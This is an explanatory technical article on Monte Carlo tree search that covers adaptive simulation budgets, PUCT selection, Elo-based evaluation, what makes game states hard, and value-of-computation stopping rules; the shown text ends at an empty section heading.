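# Variable search budgets: spending more simulations on hard game states than on easy ones

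## Tree search, simulation budgets and how strength is measured

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use to choose moves in a game. Starting from the current state of the game, the program gradually builds a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that look good or that it has explored little. The name dates from 2006, when Rémi Coulom used the method in a Go program. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined the search with neural networks, beat the professional Go player Fan Hui. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself with the same kind of search.

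Search effort is measured in simulations, also called playouts, rollouts or visits. Each simulation is one pass of the search from the current state to a new leaf of the tree and back. A program normally runs the same number of simulations for every move, and Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Time to Think* that planners of the AlphaZero family treat that number as a fixed setting. In *Learning of Resource Allocation Strategies for Game Playing*, Markovitch and Sella (1993) remarked that human chess players vary how long they think a great deal from move to move, but that few researchers had asked how a program should do the same.

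With a variable search budget, a program can run few simulations on an easy state and many on a hard one. Judging whether this helps requires looking at both the search and how strength is measured, because a program that runs fewer simulations often appears about as strong as before, even when it cuts them from the wrong states.

### One simulation, step by step

Li, Fu and Xu (2020), in *An Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Tree Policy for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, list four canonical phases: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. In older programs, the simulation phase played moves, usually random ones, to the end of the game. AlphaZero and its relatives instead evaluate the position with a neural network, so the last two phases are now usually called evaluation and backup.

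In the selection phase the program starts at the current state and walks down the tree, picking one move at each position until it arrives somewhere new. It picks by a formula called PUCT, which Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, writes in essentially this form:

a* = argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

Here s is the position, a is a candidate move and a* is the move that selection follows. Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found for the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win for the player to move. P(s,a) is the policy prior, the probability the network gives the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and N(s) is the number that have passed through the position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration; Braun uses 1.5 in training. The first term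 rewards moves that have done well, while the second rewards moves with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

Expansion adds the new position to the tree as a leaf. During evaluation, the network processes the leaf once and returns a prior for each legal move and an estimate of who is winning. Backup carries that estimate up the path to the current state, reversing its sign at every level because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. Each move on the path has its visit count increased by one and its average value updated.

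Suppose a state has three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations through them. With c = 1.5 the numbers might stand like this:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 + 0.30 = 0.00 |

Move B has the highest score, so the next simulation goes there. If the new leaf has a value of +0.40, B's average rises to (4 × 0.20 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.24, and the following simulation also goes to B. If the leaf's value is −0.60 instead, B's average drops to 0.04 and the following simulation goes to A.

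When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. After the seventeenth simulation, A still leads B by 11 visits to 5, although B now has a much higher average. If the three averages then stayed at 0.10, 0.24 and −0.30, B would overtake A in visits at simulation 42. A program with a budget of 40 simulations would therefore play A, and one with a budget of 42 would play B. In a state where A had both the higher prior and the higher value, the program would play A with either budget.

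MCTS can stop at any point because the visit counts give a usable answer after every simulation. Alpha-beta search, the classical method of chess programs, examines every move to a set depth, skipping branches that provably cannot affect the result. With iterative deepening, it repeats this search at depth one, two, three and so on until time runs out. In *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Baier and Winands (2015) point out that if time runs out partway through an alpha-beta iteration, the program can use only the moves at the current state that the iteration has explored completely, whereas an interrupted MCTS program can use its whole search. An MCTS program can therefore check very often whether to end the search. Baier and Winands give the example of applying this test, called a stopping rule, every 50 simulations.

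### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A fixed budget gives every move the same number of simulations or the same amount of time. An adaptive budget varies with the state or with how the search is going, so researchers report the average budget, which is the mean number of simulations the program used per move.

Simulations are a cleaner unit of search than seconds. Braun counts them so that a faster machine finishes sooner instead of searching more, and so that other work on the machine can't change how much search a move gets. The count leaves out the time the program spends deciding when to stop. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) limited how often each search checked whether to stop, because each check took time for another pass through a neural network.

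Markovitch and Sella classified allocation strategies by when the program decides how much to search, and later writers on the subject have kept their terms. A static strategy fixes the allocation for all moves before the game starts, for example by spending 1,600 simulations on every move or by always doubling the budget between moves 10 and 30. A semi-dynamic strategy sets the budget for each move just before searching it, so it can use the game state but no results from that search. A dynamic strategy decides while the search is running and can use its results, but only after some searching has been done.

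Markovitch and Sella's own checkers program was semi-dynamic, meaning that it decided how much effort to spend on a move before the search began. It had a fixed number of deep searches to use over a game. It learned where to use them from examples that it generated and labelled by how useful the extra effort had been, and its play improved. The planner that Muppidi and colleagues built in 2026 for real-time games also decides before the search, using a small network that takes the game state as input and picks the planning time.

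All of this concerns how simulations are divided among states. MCTS also divides them among the moves of a single state, as in the example above, where A received 11 and C received 1. This uneven division does not end the search. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an example with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, the worse of which wins with probability 0.4. The search never stops sampling the worse machine, whose share of the simulations falls only as 1/√N, where N is the total, so halving that share takes four times as many simulations. AlphaZero's search likewise continues until it has used its budgeted number of simulations, even if the best move is already clear.

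Many papers with "budget" in their titles are about dividing simulations within one state. Li and colleagues allocate a given number of simulations to raise the probability of picking the best move. Gumbel AlphaZero, which *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses, draws a set of candidate moves and drops the weaker ones in rounds until one is left. *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) covers games with hidden information, where a program may search several guesses at the hidden part in separate trees. Its method moves simulations from trees with a clear winner to trees without one, but keeps the total for the turn the same.

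*ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) contrasts a fixed-budget problem, in which the program must answer after exactly T samples, with a fixed-confidence problem, in which it stops once it can be right with probability at least 1 − δ. A fixed-confidence program automatically adapts its budget, because close decisions take more samples to settle. For simplified trees two moves deep, the paper shows that the probability of a bad choice falls roughly as exp(−T/H), where H grows with the inverse square of the gaps in value that the search must resolve. If all the gaps are halved, the search needs about four times as many samples for the same reliability.

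### What more search buys

Matches measure playing strength, and the usual scale for reporting them is Elo, after the rating system of competitive chess. If a program scores a fraction p of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, its Elo difference from the opponent is

D = 400 · log10( p / (1 − p) )

An even score of 50% corresponds to an Elo difference of zero, and near that score each additional percentage point adds about 7 Elo. Lan and colleagues report scores of 46.5% and 61.4%, or about −24 and +81 Elo, which come up often in discussions of adaptive search.

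Braun tested one frozen chess network against one opponent, changing only the number of simulations per move. The scores are Braun's, and the last column is calculated from them with the formula.

| Simulations per move | Score | Elo difference from the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.318 | −133 |
| 400 | 0.537 | +26 |
| 600 | 0.580 | +56 |
| 1,000 | 0.662 | +117 |
| 1,600 | 0.748 | +189 |

The network was the same in every row, so the whole gain comes from search. Braun fitted a trend of about 81 Elo per doubling of the simulation budget to the middle and deep part of the sweep, and warns that the steps between neighbouring rows are noisy. In this range, halving a fixed budget should lose about 81 Elo, so another method of saving half the simulations has to lose less than that to be an improvement.

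The rate is much the same in Lan and colleagues' experiments on NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. A fixed budget of 2,400 simulations scored 34% against a fixed budget of 6,400, a deficit of 115 Elo over 1.4 doublings, or again about 81 per doubling. The rate is not always constant, though. When Braun tested the project's final network against Stockfish 13, an open-source chess engine, the network's rating rose by 469 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations per move, by 189 between 1,000 and 10,000, and by 137 between 10,000 and 100,000. Diminishing returns are the obvious interpretation, although part of the flattening may be an artefact, because the larger searches ran several simulations in parallel, which makes each of them a little less well informed.

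An average gain per doubling also does not show how the gain is spread across positions. Braun compared the move the search favoured after 600 simulations with the one it favoured after 10,000, and the two were the same in 72.4% of positions. Any gain in playing strength from the extra 9,400 simulations therefore came from the other 27.6%.

### Three fair comparisons

An adaptive program differs from a fixed one in both strength and the amount of computation it uses, so reporting only one of these is little help in comparing the programs. Researchers can hold one constant and compare the other, or plot strength against computation.

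The most common claim is that a variable budget matches the strength of a fixed one with fewer simulations on average. Lan and colleagues let their adaptive program use up to 6,400 simulations on a NoGo move and played it against a program that always used 6,400. The adaptive program used 2,453 on average, 62% fewer, and scored 46.5%, a loss of about 24 Elo. This is impressive because a fixed budget of 2,400 scored only 34% against the same opponent, a loss of about 115 Elo. Without that second match, nobody could tell whether the adaptive program had chosen well where to search less or whether most of the 6,400 simulations were unnecessary anyway.

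A cleaner test compares strength at an equal average budget. The adaptive program then needs a higher limit than its opponent, so that it can use the simulations it saves on easy states for hard ones. In Lan and colleagues' test, the adaptive program had a limit of 4,000 simulations and used 1,584 on average, while its opponent always used 1,600. The adaptive program scored 61.4%, or about +81 Elo. By the exchange rate above, it played as though it had twice the simulations.

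Both of these are single points, and each depends on the threshold chosen for the stopping rule. Changing the threshold trades playing strength against computation, so the fullest comparison plots the fixed program at many budgets and the adaptive program at many thresholds, then checks which curve is higher at each level of computation. The curves can cross, as they did when Lan and colleagues stopped searches based on the policy prior alone. Their program beat the fixed baseline when the average budget was moderately reduced, but fell below it once that budget dropped under 40% of the full one. Results from a single threshold could therefore have shown the adaptive program as either stronger or weaker than the baseline. *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (Ye, Abbeel and Gao, 2022) plots such curves for 9×9 Go, with speed on one axis and winning rate on the other.

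The choice of opponent also matters, because an Elo difference measured against one opponent doesn't carry over exactly to another. At 100 simulations per move, Braun's final network was rated 2,328 against one setting of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger setting. Two programs being compared should at least play the same opponent, and preferably each other.

### How many games are enough

A match is a sample. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n games. Around an even score this gives:

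| Games | Standard error of the score | 95% margin in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | about ±48 |
| 2,048 | 1.1 points | about ±15 |

Lan and colleagues played at least 2,048 games for each result. Their 46.5% is therefore about three standard errors below an even score, with a 95% range of roughly −40 to −9 Elo. The adaptive program was a little weaker, and the paper's phrase "a similar winning rate" is fair only if a difference of 24 Elo is unimportant to the reader. The 95% range for the 61.4% result is about +65 to +96 Elo.

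Draws make the sample less noisy. Braun's matches had only 100 games each, but 56 games in the match at 100,000 simulations were draws, and the rating had a margin of error of about 45 Elo either way, compared with nearly 70 for 100 games without draws. Braun also played every opening twice, with colours reversed, and computed the margins of error by resampling whole pairs of games, so that an opening that favours one colour would not be mistaken for a difference between the players.

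A 200-game test can miss a sizeable difference in strength. Ye and colleagues tested their programs over 200 games against GNU Go, a free Go program. A fixed budget of 150 simulations won 75% of games, and their adaptive program, which averaged 76 simulations, won 71%. The standard error of that four-point difference is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from the adaptive program being 13 points worse to it being 5 points better. They trained each program three times. If all three runs played 200 games each, the interval narrows to between 9 points worse and 1 point better, without accounting for variation between runs.

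A result of "no significant difference" does not show that two programs are equally strong, because a small match will give that result for almost any two similar programs. If an adaptive program is truly 30 Elo weaker than its baseline, a match of 200 decisive games will fail to show it about three times in four. To support a claim of equal strength, the experimenter must name in advance the largest loss that would not matter, then play until the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Just narrowing the interval to ±10 Elo takes about 4,600 decisive games.

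Playing more games does not correct for a poorly chosen baseline. Ye and colleagues also ran a trained network at larger fixed budgets against the same GNU Go opponent. It won 82.0% of its games at 150 simulations, 84.5% at 400, 84.9% at 600 and 85.9% at 800. The adaptive program, with a ceiling of 800, won 85.0% at an average of 431. It used 46% fewer simulations than the fixed budget of 800, and its win rate was 0.9 percentage points lower. A fixed budget of 400 used 50% fewer, and its win rate was 1.4 points lower. The advantage from adaptivity is therefore about half a point, and the standard error of each score is about 2.5 points at 200 games.

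Where the curve is this flat, any cut in simulations appears to have no effect on strength, even a cut made at random. Strength was much lower at smaller budgets in their experiments, where a search that stopped after 30 simulations won 17% of its games. A fair test sets the baseline at a budget where more simulations still improve play, so that cutting them in the wrong positions loses games.

### The case for adaptive budgets

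The argument for varying the budget rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

Variable search budgets help only if states differ in how much they gain from search, and there is good evidence that they do. Lan and colleagues searched positions from 19×19 Go with 6,400 simulations each and recorded the point after which the best move no longer changed. That point was the first simulation in more than 62% of the positions, and the average was 692 simulations. If a program could stop every search at that point, it would need about a ninth of the simulations. The budget should depend on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from more search minus the cost of that search. This value is close to zero in most of those Go positions and large in a few.

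The program must also be able to tell hard states from easy ones with much less computation than the simulations it saves. Lan and colleagues found their stopping points by running the full search first, which is no use to a program that wants to avoid it. A playing program needs a difficulty signal, a quantity available before or during the search from which it can estimate what more search would bring. Muppidi and colleagues report that one pass of their budget-setting network takes orders of magnitude less computation than the search it controls, so computation need not be an obstacle, but making the signal accurate is harder.

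A variable budget also has to lose less strength through its errors than it gains from the simulations it saves. Searching an easy state too long wastes some simulations, but stopping too soon on a hard one can lose the game. Lan and colleagues observe that a single bad move is enough to decide a game between programs at AlphaZero's level. Even small error rates add up over a game. If a program makes 40 moves in a game and each carries a 1% chance of a fatal early stop, about a third of its games contain at least one. If doubling the budget adds 81 Elo, a rule that halves the average budget can lose up to 81 Elo to its mistakes before a fixed budget of the same reduced size does better.

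Finally, stopping a search early helps only if the program can use the time it saves. In a tournament with one clock for the whole game, time saved on this move is available for later ones. Baier and Winands point out that this time tends to accumulate towards the end of the game, so the early moves don't benefit unless the program plans longer searches from the start, expecting to cut many of them short. In a real-time game, where the game continues while the program thinks, a quick answer is useful in itself. If each move has a separate time limit and unused time doesn't carry over, stopping early saves electricity but doesn't help the program play better. Self-play training, in which a network learns from games against itself, uses billions of simulations, but skipping some of them may not save much time. When one of Braun's adaptive rules skipped about 14% of the simulations, the training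 cycle became only about 3% faster.

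## What makes a game state hard

Researchers have used at least four definitions of a hard state. A state may count as hard if more search changes the move the program plays, changes only how its visits are distributed over the moves, leads to a move with a higher value, or changes the result of the game. The same state is often hard under one definition and easy under another, so the choice of definition determines which states get more simulations.

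### Four meanings of "hard"

Each meaning of "hard" compares the program's answer after n simulations with a better answer. The better answer usually comes from a reference search, which uses the maximum budget N. Its result is used in place of the unknown best move. In the table, aₙ is the most-visited move after n simulations, πₙ(a) is move a's share of the visits by then, and Q_N(a) is move a's average value at the end of the reference search.

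| Meaning | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The best move changes | Whether aₙ differs from a_N |
| The visit distribution changes | The sum over all moves of the absolute difference between πₙ(a) and π_N(a) |
| The value of the chosen move improves | Q_N(a_N) − Q_N(aₙ) |
| The result of the game changes | Whether aₙ gives away a win or draw that perfect play would keep |

Braun compared 600 with 10,000 simulations and checked only whether the best move changed. Ye and colleagues use the visit distribution instead. A running program has no reference search, so they compare the distribution after k simulations with the one after k/2 and use the distance between them to measure how hard the state is. If moves A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of the visits after 100 simulations, and 50%, 40% and 10% after 200, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. This is twice the tolerance of 0.1 that Ye and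 colleagues chose, although A leads both times. The shift matters in self-play training, because the network learns from the whole distribution, but not in a match, where only the move counts.

To measure changes in the result, a researcher needs to know the result under perfect play, which is unknown for most positions. Chess endgames with few pieces are an exception, because tablebases list the outcome of every legal position. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style program. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that merely delayed a win did not count.

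If the reference search plays correctly, the meanings are partly nested. An early move can worsen the result only if it differs from the reference move, and the two moves can differ only if the visit distributions do. Counting shifts in the distribution will therefore find at least as many hard states as counting changed moves, and counting changed moves will find at least as many as counting changed results.

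### The definition used by Lan and colleagues

Lan and colleagues give the most careful definition, which uses the value of the chosen move. It starts from three observations. First, the true best move is unknown, but a search of N_max simulations gives a decent substitute. Second, a state may have several good moves, and finding any of them is enough. Third, a program may find a good move early by luck, so the state should not count as settled if the search later switches to a worse one.

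They first define an approximate reward for stopping after n simulations:

R(s,n) = Σₐ π(a|s,n) · Q(s,a,N_max)

Here π puts all its weight on the most-visited move. R(s,n) is therefore the value that the reference search finally gives to the move the program would have played after n simulations. A move that the search has not visited gets −1, the value of a certain loss. The uncertainty label is then

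U(s,n) = 1 if R(s,N_max) − R(s,n′) ≥ ε for some n′ from n to N_max, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a small loss of value that the experimenter is willing to accept. The minimum simulation count M(s) is the smallest n for which U(s,n) = 0. From that point on, every move the search would have returned is nearly as good as the reference move.

As an example, take a state with three reasonable moves and a reference search of 1,600 simulations. The lead changes hands three times:

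| Simulations | Most-visited move | Value of that move after 1,600 simulations | Shortfall from the reference move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–59 | A | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 60–219 | C | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 220–899 | A | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 900–1,600 | B | 0.32 | 0 |

With ε = 0.05, which is 2.5 percentage points of winning probability in a game without draws, A is an acceptable move and C is not. The label stays at 1 up to simulation 219, so M(s) = 220. A program that stopped after one simulation would have played A and lost only 0.04, but U(s,1) is still 1 because the search later switches to C. M(s) depends strongly on the tolerance. With ε = 0.03 the search has to reach B, so M(s) = 900, and with ε = 0.25 even C is acceptable, so M(s) = 1.

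The size of the reference search matters just as much. If the experimenter had stopped it at 200 simulations, when C was in the lead, the reference move would have been C, the worst of the three. If the values at that point were 0.31 for C and 0.27 for A, A's shortfall would be 0.04, within the tolerance of 0.05, and M(s) would be 1.

By construction, U(s,N_max) is always 0, because the reference search is being compared with itself. The label can change from 1 to 0 as n grows, but never back. Lan and colleagues point out that M(s) is hard to predict directly because doing so requires predicting what the rest of the search will find, so they train their networks on U(s,n) instead.

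### How much search states need

With a reference search of 6,400 simulations, Lan and colleagues found that positions in 19×19 Go needed 692 simulations on average, but more than 62% needed only one. The remaining 38% must therefore have needed about 1,800 on average. A budget of 692 for every move would be hundreds of times too large for most positions and much too small for many of the others.

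Their NoGo data look similar. With a reference search of 1,600 simulations, fewer than 10% of states had an M(s) above 160. Even if all of those needed the full 1,600 and the rest needed 160, the mean would be only about 300. They also report that 19×19 Go was much easier to speed up than 9×9 Go in internal experiments that used the policy prior to estimate uncertainty.

In Braun's chess measurements, searches of 600 and 10,000 simulations agreed 72.4% of the time, while 62% of the Go positions had settled after one simulation. These figures make chess look harder, but they don't show that it needs hundreds of times more search, because the networks differ as well as the games. A network whose first choice is usually right leaves less for search to correct. Braun's reference search is also larger, which gives the best move more time to change.

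How near-equal moves are treated probably matters too. Braun's figure counts any change of move as a disagreement, even if the two moves are equally good, while M(s) allows a change that loses less than ε. Another difference works in the opposite direction, since Braun compared only two points in the search, while M(s) requires the move to remain acceptable at every point in between. Neither study separates these causes, but Braun could easily measure the first by recounting the disagreements with a tolerance.

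Haque and colleagues' experiment suggests how much the count can shrink when only the game's result matters. They tested 1,579,833 won or drawn positions with king and queen against king and rook, in all of which a wrong move could change the result. Without any search, their strong network made such a move in 4,011 of them, or about 0.25%. With 400 simulations, it did so in 46. Endings with four pieces are much simpler than full chess, and in many of them several moves keep the win, so a program can change its move without improving the result.

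Ye and colleagues' program stopped searching when the visit distribution settled. It used about half of its budget in 9×9 Go but less than a third in five Atari games, where it averaged between 13 and 16 of 50 simulations. They attribute the larger saving to the Atari games being easier. In two Go games that they examined move by move, the search ended sooner in the opening than in the complicated closing stage. They found no relation between the number of stones and the stopping point, so a simple rule based on that number would not have reproduced this pattern.

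### How much planning helps across tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) had already found these differences between games in a broader study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of the rules. After training it with search on eight tasks, they compared versions that did and did not search when choosing moves in the final evaluation. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

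| Task | Score without search at evaluation |
|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Hero | 100.3 |

Removing search after training greatly reduced performance only in Acrobot and Go. In Go, the win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% with 150 simulations per move to 40% with none, a drop of about 230 Elo. On the other tasks, the network had already learned most of what search could add. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that for many standard tasks it might be sensible not to search at all after training.

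More search could even do harm. Raising the budget to as many as 625 simulations on the seven tasks other than Go improved results slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but worsened them on Minipacman. The median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal budget, probably because errors in the learned model build up as the search looks further ahead. When the real game simulator replaced the model, the Ms. Pacman score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but part of that gain may come from information the simulator reveals that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

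Later results from programs that search with exact rules are more favorable to search during play. Muppidi and colleagues found in 2026 that play improved with the number of simulations in Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex. Braun's final chess network was rated 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, a smaller budget than those described earlier. Hamrick and colleagues' advice to avoid search therefore does not carry over to chess.

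Muppidi and colleagues cite the 2020 study as showing that the value of extra simulations varies sharply from state to state. But the study compared whole tasks, and a task average can hide almost any pattern among states. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, MuZero solved 97% of puzzles with search and 85% without. Search may have produced that 12-point gain by helping a lot in a few states or a little in many.

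Muppidi and colleagues have more direct evidence about states from their planner. In Tetris, it used the smallest budget almost exclusively on boards that were about 5% full, and larger ones on boards that were 25–32% full, where a badly placed piece does more harm. Its choices also reflect time pressure, because the game continues while it plans. In Pac-Man, it planned least when a ghost was close. A wrong move is most dangerous then, but there is also the least time to plan.

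### Testing the definitions on difficult cases

The four meanings of "hard" are easiest to tell apart on states already known to be hard or easy. The table shows whether each of five such states counts as hard under each meaning.

| Case | Best move | Visit distribution | Value of chosen move | Result of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensible move | Easy | Sometimes hard (wrong) | Easy | Easy |
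| Two equally good moves | Often hard (wrong) | Often hard (wrong) | Easy | Easy |
| Every move loses | Often hard (wrong) | Often hard (wrong) | Usually easy | Easy |
| Network confident and wrong, reference search right | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Refutation beyond the reference search | Easy (wrong) | Often easy (wrong) | Easy (wrong) | Hard |

**Forced moves.** If there is only one legal move, search cannot change the choice, and the state is correctly classed as easy under all four meanings. The program's estimate of who is winning may still swing widely, so a rule based on changes in the estimate would waste simulations here. When there are several legal moves but only one sensible one, as when a player must recapture a queen, the visit distribution can make the state look harder than it is. MCTS explores more widely at first, so the sensible move might have 80% of the visits after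 50 simulations and 90% after 100. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, although the move was never in doubt. Ye and colleagues correct for this by projecting both distributions forward to the full budget before comparing them.

**Equally good moves.** Two moves of equal value can alternate as the best move for as long as the search runs. If the search measured difficulty by counting these changes, it would spend its whole budget on a choice that doesn't matter. The tolerance ε is meant to handle this case. Lan and colleagues mention it as a weakness of relying on the policy prior, because a state then counts as uncertain whenever the final move differs from the predicted one, even if both are good.

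When every move loses, the leading move may also keep changing during the search, but the values all end up near −1, so the shortfall stays small. This is consistent with Braun's offline study of chess positions, in which more search helped little in positions that were already decided or where visits were spread very widely. It helped most in contested positions with a moderate concentration of visits. The value-based definition can go wrong if the search has found the loss after some moves but not yet after others. A move rated −0.80 then looks much better than one rated −0.97, although a perfect opponent would beat both. Whether this is an error depends on the opponent. Against one that makes mistakes, it is worth finding the move that is harder to answer, and a definition based on perfect play does not account for that.

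A game state can be hard because the network is confident in a wrong move. In a trap, for example, a move looks excellent until the search finds the refutation. Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives the losing move a prior of 0.99 and the other move 0.01. The search currently values the losing move at 0.40, unvisited moves start 0.2 lower (the reduction Braun uses), and c = 1.5. Under the PUCT formula, the search first visits the other move after about 350 simulations. If that move's prior were 0.05, the search would first visit it after about 35.

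During those 350 simulations, neither the best move nor the visit distribution changes. A program that compares its search results after 100 and 200 simulations will therefore classify the state as easy. All four meanings classify it correctly in the table only because they are applied at the end of a reference search that has found the answer.

A hard state can look easy when the reference search is too small to find the refutation of a bad move. Haque and colleagues describe a won chess endgame in which the network's top-ranked move, Kc3, only draws. The value network rated the position after Kc3 at 0.91 and the position after Kd3, which wins, at 0.85. The search also ranked Kc3 first and switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. With a reference search of 1,600 simulations, the reference move matches the program's first choice, so the state appears to need no search.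 With a reference search of 20,000, it would be among the hardest in the collection.

In another of their positions, the network's first choice, the pawn move d4, wins. The search then switched to a king move that only draws, preferred it up to 1,600 simulations, and settled on d4 at 2,700. If the 1,600-simulation result is the reference, d4 is labelled a mistake when the difference in value exceeds the tolerance. A network trained on that label would learn to keep searching until it had replaced the winning move with a drawing one.

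### Hardness depends on the network and the maximum budget

These cases show that M(s) depends on the network and N_max as well as the position, and that changing either the network or N_max can change M(s) a great deal.

Haque and colleagues measured the effect of the network by running the same endgames with an early snapshot from the same training run. In king and queen against king and rook, the weak early network made mistakes that worsened the result in 141,104 positions without search, compared with 4,011 for the strong one. With 400 simulations, the weak network's mistakes fell to 3,750, so search reduced them about as much as the rest of training did. Well over 100,000 positions that needed search early in training no longer needed it later. If difficulty labels collected from an old network are used to set a newer network's search budget, it will therefore search many positions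 that it already plays correctly.

However, a search can run longer with a stronger network. Ye and colleagues' adaptive program averaged 76 simulations in 9×9 Go over three training runs, but it averaged 96 with another trained network under the same rule and limit of 150. That network won 82% of its games at a fixed 150 simulations, against 75% for the earlier ones. When they raised the limit to 800 and left the tolerance unchanged, the average rose to 431. Part of the increase is automatic, because their rule requires at least a fifth of the maximum budget, but the rest shows that a search may count as settled under one limit and as still changing under a larger one.

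A bigger reference search does not reliably solve the problem. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver supplies the winning moves. On 22 difficult puzzles, its strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the budget was repeatedly doubled to 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose and then fell. A much weaker network improved steadily, but reached only about 60% at 102,400 visits, still below the strong network's 74% at 100 visits.

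Puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames show that large searches can fail, but not how often, because the puzzles are much harder than ordinary positions. One of them has a single winning move, which KataGo did not find even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600, almost every visit went to a losing move, and both KataGo's preferred move and its visit distribution had settled on the wrong answer.

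In another puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Husna and Müller found that KataGo estimated a high chance of winning for both the winning and the losing moves. The tolerance ε does not help in such a state because it treats moves with similar values as equally good, and here the network gave similar values to moves that lead to opposite results.

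## When another simulation is worth its cost

The measures of hardness described so far need a finished reference search, which a program choosing a move doesn't have. It has to estimate in advance whether more simulations are likely to improve its move enough to justify the time they take. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how game programs can make this estimate, and most later work on the subject starts from their formula.

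### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision of the same kind as a move in the game. A search step earns nothing by itself. It pays only if it leads the program to play a better move, so

value of computation = expected value of the move chosen after the step − value of the move that looks best now − cost of the step

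Suppose the best move has an estimated value of α, and the next step will re-examine some other move. Let p(x) be the probability density of that other move's estimated value after the step. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that dates from about 1990, gives the expected benefit as

E[benefit] = ∫ from α to ∞ of p(x) · (x − α) dx

Results below α add nothing, because the program would keep its present choice. If the step re-examines the best move instead, the benefit comes from finding that it is worse than the second-best move. The integral then runs over x below β, the value of the second-best move, and the gain is β − x.

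Suppose move A has an estimated value of 0.40 and move B has 0.30. Another simulation of B will raise its estimate to 0.50 with probability 0.2 or lower it to 0.25 with probability 0.8. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.02, so the simulation is worth running at a cost of 0.01 but not at 0.03. If the higher estimate were 0.39, the benefit would be zero because the program would still choose A.

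The program repeatedly takes the step with the highest net value, and plays its best move when no step has a positive net value. The calculation treats each step as though it were the last before the move, which Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption. It also assumes that a step changes the value of only one move at the current state, and that the cost of time can simply be subtracted. It requires the density p, which Russell and Wefald's program took from statistics on Othello positions.

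Russell and Wefald reported that their program soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions. In the later version, Russell set the cost of time so that the program would play at least as well as alpha-beta. Against alpha-beta searching to depth 2, it won 8 of 16 games and examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against depth 6, it won 6 of 8 games and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to judge strength reliably, since a player would win at least six of eight against an equal opponent about one time in seven. The saving in positions is too large to be an accident, but it doesn't account for the time the program spent calculating the value of each step.

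### From Othello to Monte Carlo tree search

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) applied the same idea to MCTS. The selection formulas of MCTS come from the theory of slot machines, in which every pull of a bad machine costs money. Hay and colleagues point out that simulating a bad move, by contrast, takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The slot-machine theory also assumes an endless series of pulls, so it has no rule for when to stop.

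They replaced it with a decision process about the search itself. Its state is the list of simulation results so far. At each point the program either simulates one of the moves, at a cost of c, or stops and plays the move with the highest expected value. A policy that makes N simulations is therefore worth

E[ highest expected value at the end − c·N ]

On average, the best policy therefore never uses more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing the true best move would add 0.05 to the expected result, and c is 0.0001, the average can't exceed 500 simulations. A single search may run much longer. Hay and colleagues give an example with one move known to win half the time and another that wins either a third or two thirds of the time. Whenever the second move's simulated wins and losses are equal, the program's estimate of that move returns to its starting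 value. This can happen any number of times, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough.

### Why the single-step estimate stops too early

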